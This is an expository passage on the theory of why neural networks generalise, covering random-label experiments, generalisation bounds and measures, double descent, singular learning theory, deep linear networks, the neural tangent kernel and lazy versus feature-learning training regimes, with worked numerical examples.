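Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran something close to the Rademacher experiment on real networks. They replaced every label in an image collection with a random one, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained standard networks without changing any hyperparameters. These are the results, with the usual precautions against overfitting switched off, for a small network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

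| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The random labels contained no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorised them. Training time increased by only a small factor. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly when the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

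The team also proved that memorising doesn't take a large network. For n examples with d input numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels. The construction places the examples along a line and puts a bend in the network's output just before each one. Each bend can then correct the output at the next example without changing it at earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiments, this takes about 102,000 weights.

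The random-label result rules out explanations based only on the architecture, the learning rule and the images. Any bound they give on the gap would also apply to the random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the full class of networks. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, because that measure ignores the true labels too.

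Zhang and colleagues tested another common explanation, that networks generalise because engineers use regularisation, meaning measures such as weight decay, dropout and data augmentation that discourage overfitting. Switching them all off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With weight decay and dropout switched on, the network could still fit 91% of the random labels. So regularisation helps, but it is neither necessary for generalisation nor enough to ensure it.

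The experiment did not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the weights that training found. One candidate was the size of the weights. When a linear model has more weights than examples, many settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the shortest weight vector. But the team found that smaller weights did not always mean lower test error. On handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error of such a model, from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though it raised the length of the weight vector from about 220 to 390.

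### Bounds that grow with the data

Over the next few years theorists proved many bounds that depend on the trained weights. A typical one multiplies the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's matrix can stretch an input) by the distance the weights moved during training, then divides by the square root of the number of examples.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. Training stopped once the score for the correct digit beat all the others by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. The bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved farther and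 the spectral norms grew. At those rates, 16 times as much data would reduce test error to less than a third and make the bound more than six times as large.

This is worse than being too large by a constant factor, since a bound with only that flaw might still describe correctly how error depends on data. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches. But Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and built an example simple enough for them to prove it.

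Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is a small vector that points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The noise is D random numbers unrelated to the label, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, m. Gradient descent takes one step on a linear predictor whose weights all start at zero. The signal weights then point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

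The predictor's score for an input, multiplied by the correct label, is positive when the answer is correct. With the sizes that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a training example, the noise weights contain a copy of that example's own noise, which contributes about 32. On a new example, the noise matches nothing in the weights, so its contribution is random, with a typical size of 32√(m/D), or about 1 for m = 1,000 training examples and D = 1,000,000 noise dimensions.

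| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| New example | 4 | about 1 either way | about 3 to 5, correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

The predictor is therefore almost always right on new data, yet it misclassifies every example in a copy of the training set with the noise reversed. This copy is just as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but we must exclude the same ones for every predictor. Whichever we exclude, some training set remains along with its reversed copy. The predictor learned from that training set has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed copy, so any bound that covers both datasets must allow a gap of nearly 1 between true error and error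 on a dataset.

Shrinking the class doesn't help, because the proof still works if the class contains only predictors that gradient descent would produce, all of which have a tiny test error.

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Nagarajan and Kolter placed one class of points on a sphere of radius 1 and another on a sphere of radius 1.1, both in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,000 and 65,000 points, and test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, which gives another ordinary dataset. The network misclassified all of these points. Its boundary ran between the spheres in most places, but bulged around each training point far enough to enclose the point opposite. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general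 learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities, which rarely affect predictions on new data.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. It concerns bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, and these fail because of a dataset on which the predictor does worse than its true error, which is the opposite of overfitting. A bound that limited only how much worse the test error could be might still work, although Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the usual candidates don't. The theorem also doesn't cover training with weight decay, or arguments that don't use uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter designed the data for the purpose, so the theorem proves that uniform convergence can fail, but not that it fails on photographs. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) mentions two later attempts to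 make uniform convergence work in similar situations, but each relied on either a stand-in for the trained predictor or a restricted version of the problem.

### Ranking networks by complexity

Even a vacuous bound could be informative if it were higher for networks that overfit more. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether 40 complexity measures ranked networks correctly in this sense. They varied seven hyperparameters, with three values each, to get 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and trained over 10,000 networks counting repeats. They stopped training at the same loss each time, so that a measure couldn't predict overfitting just by tracking training loss.

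They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the gap between training and test error. For a second score, they compared only networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. This was meant to catch measures that correlate with the gap only because they track something else, such as depth. A measure that used each network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 on the first but only 0.11 on the second.

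| Measure | All networks | One change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral-norm bound did worse than guessing, even though it comes from a respectable theorem. Sharpness did best on convolutional networks for small images but later failed on transformers.

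An average can also hide failures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs, using two image collections and varying width, depth, learning rate and the amount of data. On the kind of change it predicted worst, no measure did better than chance, and each measure had some change for which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most could predict the effect of more data, but all had trouble with width and depth.

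This standard is severe, and Newton's theory would also fail it if Mercury's orbit were one of the tests. But changing a network's width is an ordinary test, and a theory of why large networks generalise should correctly predict the effect.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for such failures. Its result covers any formula that estimates the test error from the training set and the trained predictor. If the class of predictors has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, every such formula is off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the possible combinations of learning algorithm and data.

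For example, a network might be able to learn any labelling of 100 equally likely inputs with two possible labels. After it has trained on 50 of them, the true labels of the other 50 could be anything. If it guesses all of those correctly, its error over the 100 inputs is 0, and if it gets half of them wrong, its error is 25%. The training set and the predictor are the same in both cases, so the safest estimate from them is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points either way.

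Taking the learning algorithm into account as well doesn't guarantee a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns certain problems well, no bound for it can be tight for all data. Most of the data their theorem covers looks nothing like photographs or text, so a tight bound for photographs may still be possible, but its proof would have to use some fact about photographs.

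### Bounds that are not vacuous

The worked bound treats every predictor on the list alike. A small change removes that restriction. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h a share P(h) of a total of 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all the shares are equal, this gives the earlier bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* points out. But the shares can also be larger for predictors with short descriptions, for example 2^(−k) for a predictor that takes k bits to write down in some code. The bound then depends on the description length of the network that training found, not on how many others the architecture could have produced. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits gets the bound of 0.08 even if it started with a billion weights.

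This bound passes the random-label test. Each random CIFAR-10 label carries log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them can't have a description much shorter than 166,000 bits, except by an extraordinary coincidence. At that length the formula gives 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

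PAC-Bayes bounds develop the same idea. They apply to a probability distribution over networks around the trained one, and the guarantee weakens as that distribution moves further from the probabilities assigned beforehand. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, the weights can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. The old argument for flat minima relied on this saving. In 2017 Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used such a bound to get a non-vacuous guarantee for networks trained on handwritten digits. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites a later bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

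Generalisation bounds are harder to prove for language models, because the words in a text aren't independent of one another and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues overcame both problems in 2024 and proved non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights. Some of these bounds become tighter as models grow, since larger models can be easier to compress. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues derived bounds that also fit how loss falls as model size and data increase together.

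However, a bound can be non-vacuous and still be loose. A model that guesses evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary needs 15.6 bits per token, so a bound of 14 bits would count as non-vacuous, though a good model needs only a few. The bounds also apply to the network in its compressed form, so they don't contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. In the signal-and-noise example, deleting the noise weights would leave a tiny predictor with an excellent bound, but that bound wouldn't apply to the predictor that gradient descent produced. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compression does something similar in real networks.

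A bound can be true and tight without explaining anything. Testing a finished network on 10,000 held-out images gives its true error to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, which is far tighter than most theoretical bounds. But Dziugaite and colleagues point out that such a test explains almost nothing as a theory, because it doesn't predict what would happen with another architecture or dataset. At the other extreme, the VC dimension gives predictions for every dataset, but they are wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues think a good theory has to lie somewhere between the two.

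Compression bounds partly explain why these networks generalise. They correctly imply that a network trained on scrambled labels will perform poorly on new data, and they link performance to a measurable property of the trained network. But using such a bound to find the effect of doubling the width requires training the wider network and compressing it. The bound replaces the question of why the network generalises with the question of why training found a compressible network that fits the data. That is progress, and the second question is probably easier to study, but it still needs an answer.

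### Double descent and benign overfitting

Textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more flexible. The error falls while the model is too simple and rises once the model starts fitting noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues popularised a longer curve, known as double descent, in which the error falls again as the model becomes still more flexible. The peak comes around the point where the model is just flexible enough to fit every training example, and the second fall sometimes takes the error below its earlier minimum.

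A linear model that fits a noisy label exactly can be badly wrong on new inputs. Suppose the right output is always 0, but noise has given the only training example a label of 0.5. If the model multiplies its input by a single weight, and the example's input is 0.1, the weight must be 5 to fit the label. The model then outputs 5 instead of 0 for a new input of 1.

If the model instead has 100 weights and each input consists of 100 random values of +1 or −1, infinitely many settings fit the example. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, in which every weight is 0.005 or −0.005. The model still outputs exactly 0.5 on the training example, but on a new input the 100 small contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.05. At the peak of the curve, only one setting fits the noise, and it may predict very badly on new inputs. With more weights than that, many settings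 fit, and the smallest spreads the noise across so many weights that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

This also illustrates benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data perfectly but still does well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn prefer the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies a bad result. Peter Bartlett and colleagues studied it in linear regression and described the learned function as a simple part that predicts well plus a spiky part that passes through the noise. Overfitting is benign only if the noise gets spread out but the signal doesn't. If the right output had been the first of the 100 values, the model with one training example would have given that value a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. The signal has to lie in a few directions where the inputs vary a lot, and there have to be many other directions for the noise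 to spread across.

Benign overfitting is hard to explain with classical theory, which relies on bounds on the gap between training and test error. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, no predictor can have an error below 10% on new labels. A model that fits its training labels perfectly therefore has a gap of at least 10 points, however much data it was trained on. No bound on the gap can shrink to zero, even though the model may be nearly as good as possible.

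It is less clear how much of this applies to the networks people use. In the experiments with partly randomised labels, test error rose steadily with the noise, so the overfitting was not entirely benign. Many language models never fit all their data. Sterkenburg and colleagues also mention Alicia Curth and colleagues, who found that for some older methods, such as decision trees, the second descent disappears and the curve becomes an ordinary U when error is plotted against the effective number of parameters. Their analysis didn't cover deep networks.

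### Was the older theory enough?

Wilson argues that none of these phenomena requires a new theory of generalisation. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, which means that a method should allow complicated functions but prefer the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, which could easily overfit. The loss penalises higher powers more heavily, for example by adding 2^j times the square of the coefficient of x^j. The functions y = x and y = x⁵ both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the first has a penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 32. The model therefore favours low powers and uses high ones only when they are needed to fit the data. It fits both simple and complicated patterns sensibly, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly.

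Other old methods behave similarly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that prefers smooth functions, gave the same results in the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. It fit the training data perfectly, and its accuracy on new data fell gradually as more labels were randomised. Physicists had described double descent by 1989. Wilson finds that in both linear models and networks, the number of weight directions firmly fixed by the data rises up to the double descent peak and then falls, as test error does. The bounds that reward short descriptions had been in textbooks for years. Wilson argues that theorists were surprised in 2016 because they had concentrated on measures like the VC dimension, which penalise a model for everything it could have learned.

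This is a convincing reply to the claim that deep learning contradicts what statisticians knew, but a less convincing explanation of why networks generalise. The polynomial's loss includes a term that favours low powers, whereas nobody wrote a preference for simplicity into a network. Wilson cites experiments in which larger networks end up more compressible, and suggests that compressible solutions take up a larger share of the space of weights as networks grow. He calls the reason a fascinating open question. He also excludes from his claim several things that he thinks do set deep learning apart, most importantly that networks learn their own features.

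The main addition in 2026 is a philosophical objection to these explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that they use "simple" in a different sense from the classical theory. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of predictors, and a theorem connects it to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer accounts, it is a property of a single predictor, such as having small weights, a smooth graph or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties, and say that the newer accounts rely on the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. The length of a description also depends on the language used, because a code can give any chosen network a one-bit name if it makes the names of others longer.

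Wilson has part of an answer, because the bound with shares P(h) is a theorem about individual predictors and holds for any code that someone fixes before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this but reply that the bound is tight only if some predictor that fits the data also has a short description in that code, which depends on the data. They are right about that, and it agrees with the lesson of the theorem by Gastpar's team. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an explanation. Wilson has explained how a flexible model can avoid overfitting when the data have a simple pattern, but not why photographs and sentences have patterns that are simple for neural networks.

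Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers. One is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that datasets have patterns a machine can find partly because people choose what to measure and how to sort it. This seems plausible for a curated collection such as CIFAR-10 but, as they acknowledge, less so for text collected from the internet. A more modest approach is to look for separate assumptions that suit each kind of data.

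### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to derive a network's preference for simplicity from the geometry of its weights. It concerns Bayesian learning, which doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights depends mainly on a cost,

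nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Regions with a lower cost get more probability. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the good settings become scarce as we ask for a loss closer to the minimum. The volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

For the loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. For w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly, as ε^¼, so λ is ¼. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, each parameter contributes ½, so λ is d/2. Neural networks can have a much smaller λ, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the two-weight network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², only movement away from the curve ab = 1 raises the loss, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

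The balance between accuracy and simplicity changes with the amount of data. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, while region B has a lower loss of 0.01 but a λ of 100. With 50,000 examples, the free energy is about 1,108 for A and 1,582 for B, so the learner strongly favours A, the simpler region. With 200,000 examples, it is about 4,122 for A and 3,221 for B, so the learner favours B.

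This comes closer than most theories to answering Breiman's question about the effective number of parameters. An ordinary model has 2λ parameters, so 2λ is a natural definition of the effective number for a network as well. If the model can represent the truth and the number of examples, n, is large enough, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. A network with a million weights and a λ of 500 would then have about the same expected excess loss as an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters.

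The standard objection is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning. The result of gradient descent depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the initial weights, none of which affect the Bayesian probabilities. For example, gradient descent gets stuck when a ReLU network's hidden units all output zero on the training data, whereas a Bayesian learner would give those weights a low probability. The formula is also an approximation for large n, and theory alone doesn't settle whether n is large enough for a network with billions of weights.

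Some experiments suggest that the choice of training method may matter less for generalisation than it seems. Wilson describes work in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with a low training loss. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way. We would expect this if, among settings with a low training loss, those that generalise vastly outnumber those that don't, because almost any method of finding a low loss would then work. But random guessing is feasible only for small problems, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

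Showing that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner would not solve the problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues raise. A small λ means that a solution occupies a lot of parameter space, but the solution may still be wrong on new data. A network starts with the same bias towards certain solutions whether its training labels are true or random, and when trained on random labels it reached only 9.8% accuracy on new data.

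## What can be calculated exactly about training?

For the line y = wx, a short calculation gave the whole course of training. Nobody can do this for neural networks in general, because a network's output is a nonlinear function of both its input and its weights. Theorists therefore remove one of these nonlinearities, let the network become infinitely wide, or invent very simple data. Each simplification makes something calculable but leaves out part of what happens in real training.

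| Simplified case | What theorists can calculate | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | When training picks up each pattern in the data | Every nonlinear function of the input |
| Linearised network | The final predictor and its average test error | Changes in the network's internal features |
| Infinitely wide network in the rich regime | How the whole population of hidden units moves | Effects of finite width, and usually a closed formula |
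| Small network on invented data | How many examples the network needs | Realistic data |

### Linear layers, nonlinear training

A deep linear network is a network without ReLUs or anything similar, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A product of matrices is just another matrix, which means that such a network can't compute anything linear regression couldn't. But its layers' weights multiply one another, so its training is still nonlinear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found formulas for this training. (Andrew Saxe later led the tests of the information bottleneck.)

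They split the relation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. In data about living things, for example, one mode might link being an animal with being able to move. Suppose the starting weights of a two-layer network line up with the modes. Each mode then has one number a in the first layer and one number b in the second, and the product u = ab is the amount of the mode the network has learned so far. The loss for the mode is ½(s − ab)², which for s = 1 is the two-weight loss from the discussion of flat minima.

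With a very small learning rate, gradient descent becomes a smooth flow:

da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. By the product rule, u changes at the rate b·da/dt + a·db/dt, which is (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the mode is half learned at

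t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at t = 1.04, when a mode of strength 1 has only reached 0.008. The weaker mode is half learned at t = 3.45. The total loss therefore drops steeply around t = 1, hardly changes until after t = 2, and then drops again. Engineers often see plateaus like this when they train real networks.

The modes are learned one after the other because the network has two layers. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both modes would be half learned at about t = 0.69. With three layers, it would be du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u), so the weak mode would start growing at about a seventh of its two-layer speed.

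This derivation requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a squared-error loss, a tiny learning rate, and starting weights that are aligned with the modes and balanced between the layers. The requirement on the starting weights looks the most artificial, since nobody knows the modes before training, but Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed nearly the same curves.

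Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with tanh units, on 32 items with 1,000 properties each. The properties came from a branching tree, so some distinctions between items were broad and others fine. The network learned the modes along similar S-shaped curves, though with some delay. This is encouraging, but tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear. They warned that the match probably depends on the task, and that the formulas should become inaccurate once the network is strongly nonlinear. A ReLU bends at zero, so a ReLU network isn't linear at the start even with small weights.

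The general pattern, that networks learn simpler functions first, has held up better than the equation. Simon and colleagues cite several studies that found this pattern in nonlinear networks, and others in which smaller starting weights or more layers strengthened it in simplified models. Unlike the linear theory, these studies mostly confirm the direction of an effect rather than predict how long learning takes.

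The theory also suggested a practical change, which was to start training with random orthogonal matrices as weights. These matrices preserve the length of every vector passing through them. Saxe and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using linear networks with up to 100 layers. Deeper networks took longer to learn from the usual random starting weights, but learning time barely depended on depth when the weights were orthogonal at the start. Similarly, the review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that in self-supervised learning, where networks train without labels, choices that work well for deep linear models also work well for nonlinear ones.

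### Freezing the features

The other simplification keeps the function nonlinear in its input but makes it linear in the weights. Near the starting weights θ₀, we can approximate any smooth network by

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(θₚ − θ₀ₚ)

where the sum runs over all the weights and the derivatives are those at θ₀. The derivatives act as features of the input x. They can be very complicated functions of x, but they stay the same throughout training, which only decides how much of each to use.

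To see how such a model learns, take one small step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss. Each weight moves in proportion to its derivative at the training examples, and each movement then changes the output at every other input. Multiplying these effects together and adding them up over the weights gives the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

The step changes the output at x by −η Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where the sum is now over the training examples. The kernel therefore measures how much correcting an error at one input changes the output at another.

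This is true of any smooth network for a small enough step, but normally the kernel changes as the weights move. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula that doesn't depend on which random weights the network starts with, and it stops changing during training. Their proof assumes an activation function without sharp bends, which excludes ReLU, although they thought this assumption was probably unnecessary.

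With a fixed kernel, training becomes kernel regression, an older method with an exact solution. Suppose there are two training examples with desired outputs 2 and 3. The kernel is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two, and the network's output starts at zero. The solution gives each example a coefficient, so that

c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 2  and  0.5c₁ + c₂ = 3

The coefficients are 0.67 and 2.67. If a new input has kernel values of 0.6 and 0.9 with the two examples, the trained network will output 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.9 × 2.67, or 2.8. During training, the average of the two errors shrinks as e^(−1.5t) and the difference between them as e^(−0.5t), because 1.5 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

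The test error is predictable too. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) gave a simple version of formulas that several groups had found. A kernel comes with a list of patterns, its eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. After training on n examples, the model captures a fraction of each pattern that they call its learnability:

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Without regularisation, the constant κ takes whatever value makes the learnabilities add up to n. Each new example thus adds exactly one unit of learnability, which the patterns share according to their eigenvalues. If vᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the true function, and the labels have no noise, the expected squared error on new data is

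n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²

Suppose a kernel has 10 patterns with eigenvalue 9 and 90 with eigenvalue 1/9, and there are 18 examples. Then κ is 1, because the strong patterns have a learnability of 0.9 and the weak ones 0.1, and 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18. The factor that multiplies the error is 18/(18 − 9), or 2. If the true function is one of the strong patterns, the expected error is 2 × (1 − 0.9)² = 0.02. If it is one of the weak ones, the expected error is 2 × (1 − 0.1)² = 1.62, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero, because the model wrongly fits stronger patterns to data from the weak one. The multiplying factor becomes very large at the peak of double descent.

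### How well do the predictions match?

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula with real networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The networks learned artificial functions and pairs of classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. Measured errors agreed well with the predicted ones, even with only 20 units per layer in one experiment. The rule that learnabilities add up to n is a theorem, but the error formula isn't fully rigorous because its derivation replaces the kernel's features with random Gaussian ones that have the same averages and correlations.

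These predictions do well on the questions for judging a theory because they are numerical and are made without fitting a constant to the learning curve. However, the formula requires the kernel's patterns and eigenvalues for the specific data, and finding them normally means building a huge matrix from the examples and analysing it numerically.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, avoided most of this work. For kernels that don't change when the inputs are rotated, they proposed that the patterns are approximately Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian data. The eigenvalues then follow from how much the data vary in each direction. For example, if the variance is 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the eigenvalue is proportional to 0.5² = 0.25 for the squared pattern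 in the first direction and to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the product of the two directions. They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. They also used the approximation to predict how kernel regression's error would fall with more data on three image collections, including ImageNet.

The title slightly overstates the result, since predictions for a real task also use its labels to measure how much of each polynomial the task contains. The approximation also breaks down when the kernel is too narrow, and on simpler data such as MNIST and tables of numbers, which look less Gaussian than complicated photographs. The most interesting finding was that the theory, which assumes fixed features, correctly predicted the order in which ordinary networks learned polynomials, even though their features changed. The time they took to learn a polynomial grew as one over the square root of its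 predicted eigenvalue, so the product in the example would take √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the square.

It does much less well at predicting how good such networks become. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reviews early comparisons, in which very wide networks agreed with the theory on small tasks such as MNIST but test results diverged on CIFAR-10. The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, linearised two widened convolutional networks:

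| Network on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did far worse than an older method with random, unlearned features, which reached 84.2%. But they also failed to fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to poor conditioning, so much of the gap may come from slow training rather than bad features. Arora, Du and colleagues removed this problem in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) by computing the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. The kernel scored only 6 percentage points below the matching finite network trained without extras such as batch normalisation.

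In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) argued for comparing networks and kernels by how fast their error falls with more data, rather than by a single difference in score, such as a gap of 6 points. On pictures of dogs and horses, a convolutional network's error fell as n^(−0.307), where n is the number of training examples. The error fell as n^(−0.213) for the network's infinite-width kernel and as n^(−0.185) for the kernel of the finite network at the start of training. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as much for the finite network's kernel. At those rates, the network's lead keeps growing as data is added. Changing the learning rate, batch size or stopping time did not remove the difference.

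The experiments covered only two-class image problems, so the exponents may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results are strong evidence that a description based on fixed features leaves out something important about why networks do well with a lot of data. The lazy description may be more accurate for fine-tuning, where engineers adapt a trained model to a narrower task. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning, presumably because they already have most of the features they need.

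### Two ways to be infinitely wide

An infinitely wide network doesn't have to be lazy. Jacot's team got fixed features because of how they scaled the network as it grew. A two-layer network with m hidden units can add up the units' contributions and multiply the total by a scaling factor. Each contribution starts as a random number of about size 1, positive or negative, so the total is typically about √m. The natural factor is therefore 1/√m, which keeps the starting output around 1 and corresponds to a standard way of choosing starting weights.

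Suppose that training has to change the output by 1, and that all m units change their contributions by the same amount δ. With a factor of 1/√m, this requires mδ/√m = 1, so δ is 1/√m. If the factor is 1/m instead, the condition is mδ/m = 1, so δ is 1.

| Width m | Change per unit with factor 1/√m | Change per unit with factor 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

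With the first factor, each unit needs to move less as the network widens, and in the limit the hidden features don't change at all. A higher learning rate wouldn't make up for this, because if every unit moved by 1, the output would move by √m. With the second factor, the hidden features must change by a noticeable amount, however wide the network is. This factor makes the gradient for each unit smaller, so the learning rate has to grow with m. It also makes the starting output shrink towards zero as the network widens.

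Several groups studied the 1/m limit in two-layer networks in 2018. They called it a mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions of many particles with their average effect. Because the limit has infinitely many units, the theory describes how the distribution of their weights changes over time instead of following each unit. Later work extended the idea to deeper networks and produced μP, a rule for scaling learning rates and starting weights. The equations for this limit are exact but much harder to use than kernel regression, and theorists usually have to solve them on a computer.

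Chizat and colleagues showed that a network can train lazily without being wide. In a network with a single hidden unit, for example, suppose the output for the input 1 is α(ab − 1). The weights a and b both start at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the desired output is 1. When α is 1, training must bring ab to 2, so both weights grow to 1.41, and the kernel, which is proportional to a² + b², doubles. When α is 100, ab only has to reach 1.01, so the weights grow by 0.5% and the kernel by 1%, and the model behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation. Chizat and colleagues proved similar results for a very broad class of models with a large enough output scale.

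They then tested which regime learns better when the right answer is known. A small "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU units labelled random inputs, and a larger "student" network learned from the labels. In a version with two-dimensional inputs, 15 examples and 20 student units, they could draw the path of every unit. With small starting weights, the student's units turned until they pointed in the same directions as the teacher's three units, but with large starting weights they barely moved. Training error was almost zero in both cases.

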